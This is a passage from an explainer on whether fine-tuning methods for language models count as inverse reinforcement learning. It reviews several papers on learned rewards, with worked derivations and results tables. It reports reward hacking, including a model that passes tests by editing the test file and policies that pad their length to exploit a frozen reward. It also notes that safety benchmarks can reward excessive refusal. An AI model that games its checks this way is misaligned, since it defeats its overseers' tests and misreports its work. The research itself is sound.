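SFT uses demonstrations, the data that the narrow reading of IRL requires, but it is not designed to find a reward. In the nested formulation of Zeng and colleagues, IRL maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, as SFT does, but adds the constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward.

This constraint excludes nothing if the reward can be any function of the prompt and the response. Under the KL penalty used in RLHF, the best policy gives a response the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by Z(x). Take any policy π, and assume that both π and the reference model give every response some probability. Define a reward by

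r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Then exp(r(x, y)/β) equals π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) times exp(c(x)/β). Multiplying by π_ref(y|x) leaves π(y|x) · exp(c(x)/β). The probabilities π(y|x) add up to one, so Z(x) is exp(c(x)/β), and dividing by it gives π(y|x) again.

Every such policy is therefore optimal for some reward. Searching over all rewards is the same as searching over all policies, so maximum-likelihood IRL yields the same policy as SFT. SFT's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

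Suppose a reference model outputs A, B and C 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time, and SFT trains it to match the expert's 70, 20 and 10 per cent. With β equal to 1 and c(x) equal to zero, the implicit rewards are ln 1.4 = 0.34 for A, ln 0.8 = −0.22 for B and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for C. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are 0.56 and 0.69, the same as maximum-entropy IRL gives with this reference model.

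The result is mathematically sound, but it is a weak reason to call SFT a form of IRL. The derivation does not depend on the training text showing good behaviour. Pre-training maximises the same kind of probability on general text, so by the same reasoning it would also be IRL, with the internet as the expert. A definition that includes pre-training cannot distinguish one way of aligning a model from another. This is the main reason the narrow reading requires an explicit reward that the developer computes and can apply to new responses.

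### What breaks the equivalence

The equivalence fails if the reward cannot be an arbitrary function. If it can depend only on politeness, as in the earlier example, IRL with a uniform reference model gives A and B 45 per cent each and C 10 per cent, while SFT reproduces the expert's 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The restricted reward fits this prompt less well, but its single weight on politeness applies to every prompt, including those for which nobody wrote a demonstration. Developers use large networks with no such strict limit as reward models, so any advantage depends on whether a learned reward generalises better in practice than a learned policy.

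SFT and IRL also differ when the policy does not yet match the expert, because most practical IRL methods train on the policy's own responses as well as the demonstrations. For example, a partly trained model may start repeating a sentence. No demonstration shows how to continue after the repetition, so SFT does not directly train the model to recover. An IRL method that samples the repeated text can give it a low reward and train the policy to avoid it.

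Small errors matter more in long responses. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic analysis of behavioural cloning, the form of imitation learning closest to SFT. If the learner makes errors at a rate ε in states the expert visits, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over T steps includes a term T²ε. A mistake can take the learner into a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely. If the learner instead trains on the states it reaches itself, with the expert supplying the right action in each, the term falls to Tε. For a response of 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

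These bounds do not show that IRL has the same advantage on language. In the more favourable case, the expert keeps correcting the learner, whereas IRL replaces the expert with a learned reward. Zeng and colleagues repeat the argument about quadratic growth, but they also cite newer work in which the guarantees and measured performance of behavioural cloning do not deteriorate over long horizons. That result assumes that training minimises the loss exactly, which is not possible in general for neural networks. Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. They also note that text generation is simpler than the usual setting, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

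### Extracting the implicit reward

If an SFT model contains an implicit reward, a developer should be able to extract it and use it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, tried to do this. They first prove the link described earlier between SFT and inverse soft Q-learning without discounting or an added penalty on the reward. The network's scores for the next token then act as Q-values, and the log-probability of each token satisfies

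log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The soft values V(s′) and V(s) cancel when summed over a whole response, except for one that depends only on the prompt, so a policy that is optimal for the log-probabilities is also optimal for r.

Using log π_SFT directly as a reward causes a practical problem. A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total, and a model can score well by stopping early. Li and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the model halfway through SFT and used the difference

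log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

as the reward for each token. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of the training made it more likely. They call the resulting method Dense-Path REINFORCE, after the simple RL algorithm that it uses.

An arithmetic problem shows how the reward can locate an error. A worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime, so the correct total is $460. Li and colleagues altered the solution to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, which gave $510. The token "2" at the start of the wrong multiplier received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed. This is only one example, but a reward on whole responses could not have located the error.

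The main experiment used four pre-trained models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They were fine-tuned on 100,000 prompts with demonstrations and then trained with RL on the same prompts. GPT-4o judged their responses against those of the SFT models on three sets of instructions. The RL-trained models won between 55.2 and 66.8 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, they gained between 0.22 and 0.46 points over SFT.

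The gains depended on the halfway checkpoint. With log π_SFT alone as the reward, win rates fell to between 40.3 and 50.6 per cent, so most of the resulting models were worse than the SFT models they started from. Li and colleagues attribute this to the bias towards short responses.

The theory gives another reason for caution about the experiment. In the notation of the derivation, the difference between the two log-probabilities is the implicit reward with the halfway model as the reference and β equal to 1. The best policy for that reward, with the matching KL penalty, is the SFT model itself. Any improvement over the SFT model must therefore come from departing from the conditions of the equivalence. Li and colleagues gave their KL penalty a weight of only 0.00001, so the policy could move much further in the direction SFT was already taking it. Their results suggest that this direction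 is useful but do not show that SFT had recovered what the experts valued.

*Beyond Imitation* also proves a bound on the error in a recovered reward in terms of the error in the policy. However, the proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with SFT assumes no added penalty, so it is unclear whether the bound covers a reward taken from an ordinary SFT model. Language models wrote some of the demonstrations, so the reward reflects patterns in their writing as well as human choices.

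On the narrow reading, SFT alone is not IRL, but SFT followed by this reward extraction is, because the developer obtains an explicit reward from demonstrations. The SFT model can be the same in both cases.

### Applying the readings to other methods

The table below applies both readings to the main training methods. "Implicit" means that a reward can be calculated from the policy, but training does not produce it separately.

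| Method | Evidence | Reward | IRL on the broad reading? | IRL on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | Implicit | Only if implicit rewards count | No |
| SFT with reward extraction | Demonstrations | Explicit | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF | Human comparisons | Explicit | Yes | No |
| DPO | Human comparisons | Implicit | Only if implicit rewards count | No |
| RLHF with AI-written comparisons | A model's comparisons | Explicit | Only if the model stands in for people | No |
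| RL with verifiable rewards | Known answers or tests | Written by developers | No | No |
| Bayesian IRL on preference feedback | Human comparisons | Explicit | Yes | No |

DPO and SFT both complicate the broad reading because neither trains an explicit reward model. Sun and van der Schaar still count DPO as IRL, so they accept implicit rewards. Excluding SFT only because its reward is implicit would therefore be inconsistent.

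The distinction between implicit and explicit rewards also matters in practice. Zeng and colleagues describe a case with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two equally often and never gives the third, and the only comparison ranks the first above the second. RLHF produces a policy that always gives the first answer, but DPO's loss is equally low for policies that usually give the third, even though no data support it. In a test on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4 rated the PPO-trained model's response better in 42 per cent of cases and the DPO-trained model's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied.

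A reward model fitted to AI-written feedback explains the AI's choices. For example, Zeng and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a data set of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, in which GPT-4 supplied the preferences according to criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. People influenced those preferences through the criteria and through GPT-4's training, but a developer who fits a reward model to them infers nothing directly from a human choice.

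A defender of the broad reading could reply that writing the criteria was itself a choice, which is how Jeon and colleagues treat language. In their framework, a robot told not to go into the water should not simply stand still, because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot has to consider what else the person might have said and infer a reward from the choice. A model that judges responses by a list of principles does not make this inference as a separate step, so the reply stretches the broad reading considerably.

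Verifiable rewards are a clearer case, because developers write them down rather than infer them from behaviour. In a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 that Zeng and colleagues describe, a response earned 1 point for the correct format and lost 1 for an incorrect one. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. Jeon and colleagues discuss robots that treat a hand-written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted, which would count as IRL on the broad reading, but standard training with verifiable rewards uses the written reward as the goal itself. That reward can omit qualities the developers want. A version of DeepSeek's model trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its responses, and its developers used SFT and preference-based training in later stages to improve its writing.

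A method's name does not establish whether it counts as IRL either. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) formulate alignment as Bayesian IRL, which uses evidence to update a probability distribution over possible rewards. They object that existing methods learn only the difference in reward between two responses and assume that the reward comes at the end of the text. Their method models the reward of each response directly and includes rewards at intermediate points. They report better results than existing approaches in reward modelling, RL fine-tuning and direct optimisation.

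Cai and colleagues, however, use preference feedback of the kind used in RLHF as their evidence. They call both the chosen and the rejected responses demonstrations, but a rejected response is not an example of the wanted behaviour. Their method is therefore IRL only on the broad reading, despite the paper's title. Anyone who searches the literature for "inverse reinforcement learning" to find out whether developers have adopted it will have to check what data each method uses.

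## Language models trained on rewards learned from demonstrations

Fitting an explicit reward to demonstrations takes more work than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it is worthwhile only if it lets developers do something they could not do with SFT alone. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether it does for language models. Most report gains over SFT, but on small models, and often with other language models writing the demonstrations or judging the results.

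### What an explicit reward could add

In best-of-N selection, or reranking, a model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. Ranking the responses by the SFT model's own probabilities instead would favour short ones.

A reward can also score responses that no demonstrator wrote, so the developer can keep training the model on its own responses, including those to prompts without demonstrations. If the reward depends on a few named properties, people can inspect how much each one counts, which they cannot do with billions of network weights. The developer could also reuse the reward to train the next model.

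Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that people can inspect, edit and reuse. They say current methods build safety into the policy's weights, so developers cannot carry it over to a new model or correct it without retraining. They call the lost effort "Alignment Waste". DPO is the clearest example, because it never produces a separate reward.

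One proposal is to learn the reward from expert data alone, without running a policy. A model would score how consistent a situation is with the expert data, and a separate, adjustable function would turn that score into a reward. Human and automated auditors would then look for cases where the reward is wrong. They would group similar errors so that an expert has fewer to review, then correct the reward and repeat earlier tests to check that the correction has not broken anything else. If an audit found that the reward penalised every answer about medicine doses, the developer could add examples of good answers, check how the reward scores other answers, and use the corrected version for both the current model and its successor.

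This is a proposal, published in a conference track for new ideas, and Malomgré and Simoens describe a difficulty with it. Deep networks generalise well, but editing one thing they have learned can damage the rest. Methods that compare each case with stored examples are easier to edit but often generalise poorly to complex data.

Their argument also supports standard RLHF, where the reward model is already a separate network that a developer could inspect, correct and reuse. Malomgré and Simoens object that RLHF leaves the reward and the policy adapting to each other, but this is more true of adversarial IRL than of standard RLHF, which fits its reward once.

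### Rewards taken from a fine-tuned model

Two papers from 2024 were early attempts to apply IRL to language models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied scalable IRL methods, including inverse soft Q-learning, as an alternative to fitting demonstrations by likelihood alone. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator to tell an SFT model's responses from those of the same model before fine-tuning. They then used the discriminator's score to choose among the SFT model's responses.

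A discriminator that compares the demonstrations directly with the model's responses can often separate them by signs of who wrote them, such as a characteristic phrase, that have nothing to do with quality. Comparing two versions of one model reduces this risk, but the discriminator can then learn only about changes that SFT has already made. Sun and van der Schaar also kept their discriminator fixed and left repeated adversarial training to later work.

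Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, did without a discriminator. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on demonstrations and then ran RL with the reward

r(x, y) = ln(π_SFT(y|x) / π_pre(y|x)),

where π_pre is the pre-trained model. A response earns a positive reward if fine-tuning made it more likely. Li and colleagues used a similar difference in *Beyond Imitation*, but with a halfway checkpoint as the baseline and a separate reward for each token.

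As in that experiment, the reward can push the policy past the SFT model. If a KL penalty with weight 1 ties the policy to the SFT model, the best policy is proportional to π_SFT · (π_SFT/π_pre). In the running example of three answers, suppose the pre-trained model gives A, B and C 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time, and the SFT model gives them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The best policy then gives them 83, 14 and 3 per cent of the time, so it chooses A more often than the expert does. It doesn't imitate the expert more closely than the SFT model does, but it is an improvement if the expert's usual answer is better than the expert's occasional ones.

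Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the 326,000 examples in Tulu-v2-mix and took the prompts for RL from UltraFeedback. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. SPIN, which applies DPO with the demonstrations as the preferred responses, scored 28.3. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where a model judges responses to open-ended instructions. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.6 to 13.2 per cent. After a correction for length, it rose only from 9.0 to 12.5 per cent, which suggests that longer responses explain much of the increase. Scores on school mathematics barely changed.

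The results with Llama-3-8B were mixed. Accuracy on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, rose from 28.4 to 41.5 per cent. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions, when the model reasoned before answering, fell from 25.7 to 18.3 per cent, which is below the score of about 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options.

### Critics that learn alongside the policy

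In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained the reward and the policy together, using only questions and expert answers. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic compares that answer with the expert's, both unlabeled, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, the policy gets one when the critic picks wrongly, and both get a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, a critic faced with two equally good answers could only guess, and the policy's reward would be random.

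The RARO experiments tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In Countdown, the model had to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's.

| Method | Countdown accuracy (1.5B model) | DeepMath accuracy (7B model) | Wins against expert poems (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
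| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RL on the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not applicable |

RARO beat every method that lacked a verifier, by margins well above the reported standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.6 points. The mathematics results need careful interpretation, though, because the expert's answer can partly substitute for a verifier. If a problem has a single right answer and the policy finds it, the critic receives two matching answers and can label them a tie. Poetry better tests what demonstrations alone can teach, and there the trained model still lost three times out of four, according to a single model judge.

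Cai and colleagues also used the critic to rerank answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament. This raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent and the 3B model's from 49.1 to 57.9 per cent. The tournament requires 15 comparisons per problem, in addition to generating the 16 answers.

On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, RARO scored 41.3 per cent and SFT scored 35.7 per cent. RARO lost most or all of this advantage when the researchers removed any one of three parts, which were the critic's reasoning, the side-by-side comparison and the store of past answers that keeps the critic from forgetting. Accuracy then fell to between 35.4 and 36.9 per cent.

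### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

RARO's learned reward replaces the verifier. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verifier and uses demonstrations to teach the qualities it cannot check. Its method, VARL, gives a response zero reward if it fails the verifier's check. Otherwise, the reward is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration.

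The bug-fixing experiment used a set of tests as the check, and its training data paired 22,000 buggy Python programs with fixes written by human programmers. VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50 to 65 per cent on 500 test programs while keeping the model's edits about as small as the human ones. RL on the tests alone reached a similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

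For stories, the demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated human stories from Reddit, and the check was whether a model judge preferred the generated story to a human one. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, as measured by a different judge, GPT-5.5. A model trained with RL on the first judge's verdict alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories.

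VARL also reduced cheating. In a coding version of Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could pass by altering the test file instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the demonstrations, and 10 per cent of them cheated this way. When Damani and colleagues followed SFT with RL on the test results, the model cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL it cheated 1 per cent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. VARL multiplies the test result by the discriminator's score, so a response that alters the tests earns close to zero once the discriminator can detect the trick. If the two were added, the same response would still earn almost a full point for passing.

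Without the verifier, VARL's discriminator taught the model to produce responses that resembled the demonstrations on bug fixing and Countdown, but it hardly improved accuracy. RARO did improve accuracy from demonstrations alone, most likely because its critic is stronger. That critic reasons about the problem and compares two answers, while VARL's discriminator scores one response at a time without reasoning. A learned reward can favour correct answers only to the extent that the critic can recognise them, and style is usually easier to recognise than correctness.

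Damani and colleagues also found that a discriminator may rely on a trivial feature. When theirs read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. They solved this by giving the discriminator short descriptions, written by another model, of each story's plot, style and tone.

### Learning to refuse

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to safety in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*. They had language models write refusals to 7,000 harmful requests, 1,000 in each of seven categories such as insults, crime and privacy. They fitted a separate reward model to each category, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B by RL. The full method, DR-IRL, also scales each update by how much the model's response differs from the demonstration and by the gap between their rewards.

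The results include a version without the scaling, which shows what each part adds. The scores below are from StrongReject, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals (higher is safer).

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| RL without IRL | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| RL with IRL rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| STAIR, a rival safety method | 0.88 | 0.85 |

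IRL rewards added 0.08 on both models. The scaling added 0.04 on Llama but 0.28 on Qwen, where IRL rewards without scaling did much worse than STAIR. Most of the improvement on Qwen therefore comes from the scaling, which is separate from IRL. Cheng and colleagues found that scaling also improved DPO and PPO.

Even the gain of 0.08 may not be due to IRL, because the data changed along with the reward. The version without IRL used general preference data on helpfulness, safety and resistance to such prompts, while the IRL rewards came from the balanced set of refusals. Training an ordinary reward model on preferences for those same refusals would separate the two effects.

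Three of the paper's four safety benchmarks also measure how often the model refuses, so a model can score better on them by refusing too readily. Llama's mathematics score rose slightly, from 85.6 to 88.1 per cent, but models rarely refuse mathematics problems, so that score is a poor test of excessive refusal. Cheng and colleagues say their rewards capture human values more faithfully than preference labels do, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because language models wrote the refusals used as demonstrations.

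### PARED: a reward with eight features

RARO's critic and VARL's discriminator are language models, so it is hard to tell exactly what they reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward simple enough to read. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from Google's Gemma-3-27B model, the response's length, and five numbers for its mix of topics.

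A logistic discriminator then learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses. It computes a weighted sum of 44 terms (the features, their squares and their pairwise products) and converts the sum into a probability that the response is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. The products let one feature change the effect of another, so extra length, for example, can have a larger effect in a harmless response than in a harmful one.

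In Wiliński and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. It answered 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data twice, once with instructions for adult users and once with stricter instructions for children of about 9 to 13. The researchers trained one policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to serve both audiences. They used a separate discriminator for each audience and kept refitting it to the policy's recent responses.

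Wiliński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the trained models' responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties and left them out. For comparison, they trained models with DPO, using the demonstrations as the preferred responses, and with RL on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

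| Training with 4,000 demonstrations | Adults | Children | Pooled win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% (75.7–81.9) |
| DPO | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% (42.4–51.5) |
| RL on the average score | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% (68.5–75.9) |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% (68.4–75.5) |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% (78.9–84.7) |
| SFT, then RL on the average score | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% (70.4–77.0) |
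| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% (83.0–88.2) |

PARED after SFT did better than SFT alone by 6.8 points, and their intervals do not overlap. Its 3.8-point lead over SFT followed by DPO is less certain. Those intervals overlap, and if the two sets of verdicts were independent, the lead would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The intervals also do not account for variation between training runs or errors by the judge. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the three win rates to 81, 77 and 74 per cent but does not change their order.

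In this experiment, PARED without SFT did worse than SFT alone. It won 72.1 per cent of the time, about the same as RL on the average score, which uses no demonstrations. The weights that PARED learned made a difference only after SFT, when RL on the average score made the model worse. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than SFT, winning 64.6 per cent of the time compared with 57.9 per cent, though the intervals overlap slightly.

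The helpfulness and harmlessness scores complicate the comparison with SFT and DPO, because they come from a model about nine times the policy's size and neither SFT nor DPO used them. PARED needs no new human comparisons, but it relies on another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations determine only how to weigh those scores against each other and against length and topic.

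When Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, averaging the two scores worked better than learning from demonstrations how to combine them. PARED after SFT won 61.8 per cent against the original model, compared with 50.1 per cent for SFT alone, and won 65.9 per cent of the decided comparisons against the SFT model. But RL on the average score after SFT reached 75.9 per cent.

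In a further test, Qwen learned from 4,000 DeepSeek-V3.2 demonstrations on UltraFeedback prompts. The win rate was 71.7 per cent for PARED alone, 66.6 per cent for PARED after SFT, and 56.1 per cent for SFT. PARED alone had a higher win rate than SFT, which is the opposite of the main result.

It is also unclear how much of the gain after SFT comes from closer imitation. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the features of the policy's responses and those of the demonstrations. PARED reduced this distance from 0.065 to 0.020 when it started from the original Qwen model, but increased it from 0.0075 to 0.024 when it started from the SFT model. The judge preferred the responses PARED produced after SFT, even though they resembled the demonstrations less on these eight features taken together.

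### Reranking with PARED

Wiliński and colleagues also tested reranking on a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, using discriminators fitted to its responses. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Gemini compared the one with the highest reward with another chosen at random. The response with the highest reward won 58.2 per cent of the time, with an interval from 54.4 to 61.9 per cent. It won 62.7 per cent of the time for children and 54.1 per cent for adults, but the interval for adults includes 50 per cent, so reranking may not have helped there.

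This result is modest given how accurate the discriminators seemed. Given a random demonstration and a random response from GPT-OSS-20B, they scored the demonstration higher 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. But telling two models apart is easier than picking the best of 16 responses from one model, especially when those responses are similar, as they were here.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When Wiliński and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations with responses that GPT-5.1 wrote under neutral instructions, the pooled figure fell from about 87 to 68 per cent. Much of the difference between the demonstrations and GPT-OSS-20B's responses therefore probably came from which model wrote them. Sun and van der Schaar tried to reduce this risk by comparing two versions of one model.

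### How the policy exploited length

PARED's reward was simple enough that Wiliński and colleagues could trace a failure to its cause. In one run after SFT, they fitted the discriminators once and then froze them. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the discriminators ranked a demonstration above a policy response just 8 per cent of the time, which means the policy's responses usually scored as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations did.

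The weights explain why. Length enters the sum as the number of tokens divided by 2,048, so the growth took it from 0.28 to 0.72. For adults, the weights were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. The change therefore added

2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² − 0.28²) ≈ 2.4

to the sum, which multiplies the odds that the discriminator gives to "demonstration" by about ten. This leaves out the terms that combine length with other features, some of which were negative. GPT-5.1's responses had tended to be longer than the original policy's, so length was a useful clue when the discriminators first learned to tell them apart. Nothing in the frozen reward told the policy when to stop.

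Refitting the discriminators during training largely prevented this. Responses averaged 648 tokens at the end of training, and the policy won 85.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model, while the policy trained on the frozen reward won 58.1 per cent. It also beat the frozen-reward policy in 84.2 per cent of direct comparisons.

Removing length from the features seems to have helped PARED almost as much as starting from an SFT model did. PARED without SFT won 84.6 per cent when length was left out, compared with 72.1 per cent when it was included. Policies trained after SFT, also without length, won 83.7 per cent with a frozen reward and 84.6 per cent with refitting. Wiliński and colleagues evaluated the policies trained without length in a separate batch, so the comparison across feature sets is only approximate. A person chooses the features before any learning begins, and that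 choice can matter as much as the IRL method.

These results both support and challenge the idea of a durable reward. As Malomgré and Simoens would hope, people could read the reward, find the fault and remove it, and the corrected reward worked even when frozen. But they found the fault only after a policy had exploited it. By the end, the refitted reward's discriminators could barely tell demonstrations from the policy's responses, so, like GAIL's final reward, it may be of little use to another model.

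### What a test at frontier scale would need

The largest model any of these groups trained had 8 billion parameters. PARED's results also come partly from distillation, in which a small model learns to behave like a larger one. SFT on the same demonstrations benefits from distillation too, so comparing the methods is still informative, but the size of the gains may not carry over to frontier models, whose developers have no stronger model to copy. Their demonstrations would have to come from human experts, or from the developer's own model with extra time, tools or checking.

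Human demonstrations would make it easier for a discriminator to reward signs that a person wrote the response, such as typing errors, instead of quality. Researchers could check for this by asking the same experts for both careful and ordinary responses. If the reward distinguishes the experts' responses from the model's, but not their careful responses from their ordinary ones, it mostly reflects who wrote the response.

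The test would also need a stronger baseline than SFT. It should compare a frontier developer's full pipeline, including RLHF, with and without a demonstration-derived reward, at equal cost. The developer should be free to spend the baseline's budget on preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. If the IRL version uses another model's helpfulness scores, the baseline should have them too.

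Human raters should compare the finished models from several training runs directly, without knowing which method produced each response. If the true win rates were 85.8 and 82.0 per cent, an experiment would need nearly 1,500 decided comparisons per model, about twice as many as in the PARED experiment, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Raters should also judge responses from several points in training, because a policy that exploits its reward can keep scoring higher while its responses get worse.

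Testing whether a reward can be reused requires a second model. In each experiment above, the researchers fitted the reward for the same model that they then trained or reranked. A direct test would freeze a reward learned with one model, train a different model on it, and compare the result with that of training on a newly fitted reward. Researchers could then correct a known fault in the frozen reward, retrain both models, and check whether they improve without getting worse at anything else.

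## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

A developer who wants to reuse or correct a learned reward needs it to capture what people want, not only reproduce what they did. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour, people make mistakes in pursuing their goals, and any formula that links goals to behaviour is partly wrong. Collecting more data on the same kind of behaviour does not solve these problems.

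### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data could single it out. The reward of an agent that always acts optimally in one environment is not identifiable, because rescaled versions of it and the all-zero reward also fit the agent's behaviour.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, as long as the agent cannot affect the number of steps. A language model can affect it, because it controls when its response ends. If each token earns an extra 0.1, a 200-token response gains 10 points over a 100-token one, and the model learns to pad its responses.

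A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Let Φ assign any number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. If Φ is zero wherever a task can end, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so the added terms do not change the ranking of policies.

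Suppose a driver goes from home to the motorway and then to work, with no discounting, and Φ is 10 on the motorway and zero elsewhere. The shaped reward adds 10 points for joining the motorway and subtracts 10 for leaving it. Someone reading that reward would conclude that the driver enjoys joining motorways and dislikes leaving them, although the total for every trip is the same as before. Adversarial IRL splits its score into a reward and a shaping term to remove this kind of distortion.

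None of this causes trouble if a machine uses the reward in the environment where the observer inferred it, because the altered rewards favour the same policies as the original. The exception is the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. In a new environment, the result depends on how the observer stored the reward. If the observer stored a number for each state and action, the number for taking the slip road includes the 10 points for reaching the motorway, even if the slip road now leads to a car park. A reward that also depends on the next state avoids this problem, because the shaping terms then cancel on any road network with the same discount factor.

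Other ambiguities come from the limited choices the observer has seen. A commuter who drives eight extra minutes to avoid a toll, but not fifteen, could consider the toll equal to nine minutes of driving or to twelve. If roadworks change the toll-free detour to ten minutes, she should pay the toll under the first reward and take the detour under the second.

Watching her choose would settle that case and narrow the range, and three well-chosen detours would reduce it from seven minutes to less than one. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh generalised this idea, showing that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a few experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that, for agents that follow the maximum-entropy rule, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors,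 determines the reward up to a constant.

Both results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and follows the assumed rule exactly. The commuter may value her time less on holiday than on a working day, and the extra observations would then describe two rewards instead of narrowing down one.

For language models, varied prompts reduce ambiguity about the reward much as varied environments do in other settings. Appending a token always has the same effect, and potential shaping cancels over a complete response. The remaining ambiguity is between qualities that occur together in the data. If every accurate demonstration is also long, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the demonstrations equally well. The two rewards would score a long, inaccurate response differently, and RL may later find such responses.

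### When people make mistakes

So far the agent has followed a known rule. People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how they fall short of it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Their argument has four premises:

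1. A person's behaviour results from a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes every habit, bias and error.
2. An observer can learn at most the behaviour. Even a complete record of what the person would do in every situation fixes only the combination of planner and reward.
3. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. For any reward whatever, some planner would turn it into the actions observed.
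4. A preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right combination.

Suppose Maya, who is trying to eat less sugar, takes a slice of cake at a party. Three simple readings predict her choice perfectly.

| Reading | Assumed planner | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | How a machine would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Offer her cake |
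| Anti-rational | Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cake away from her |
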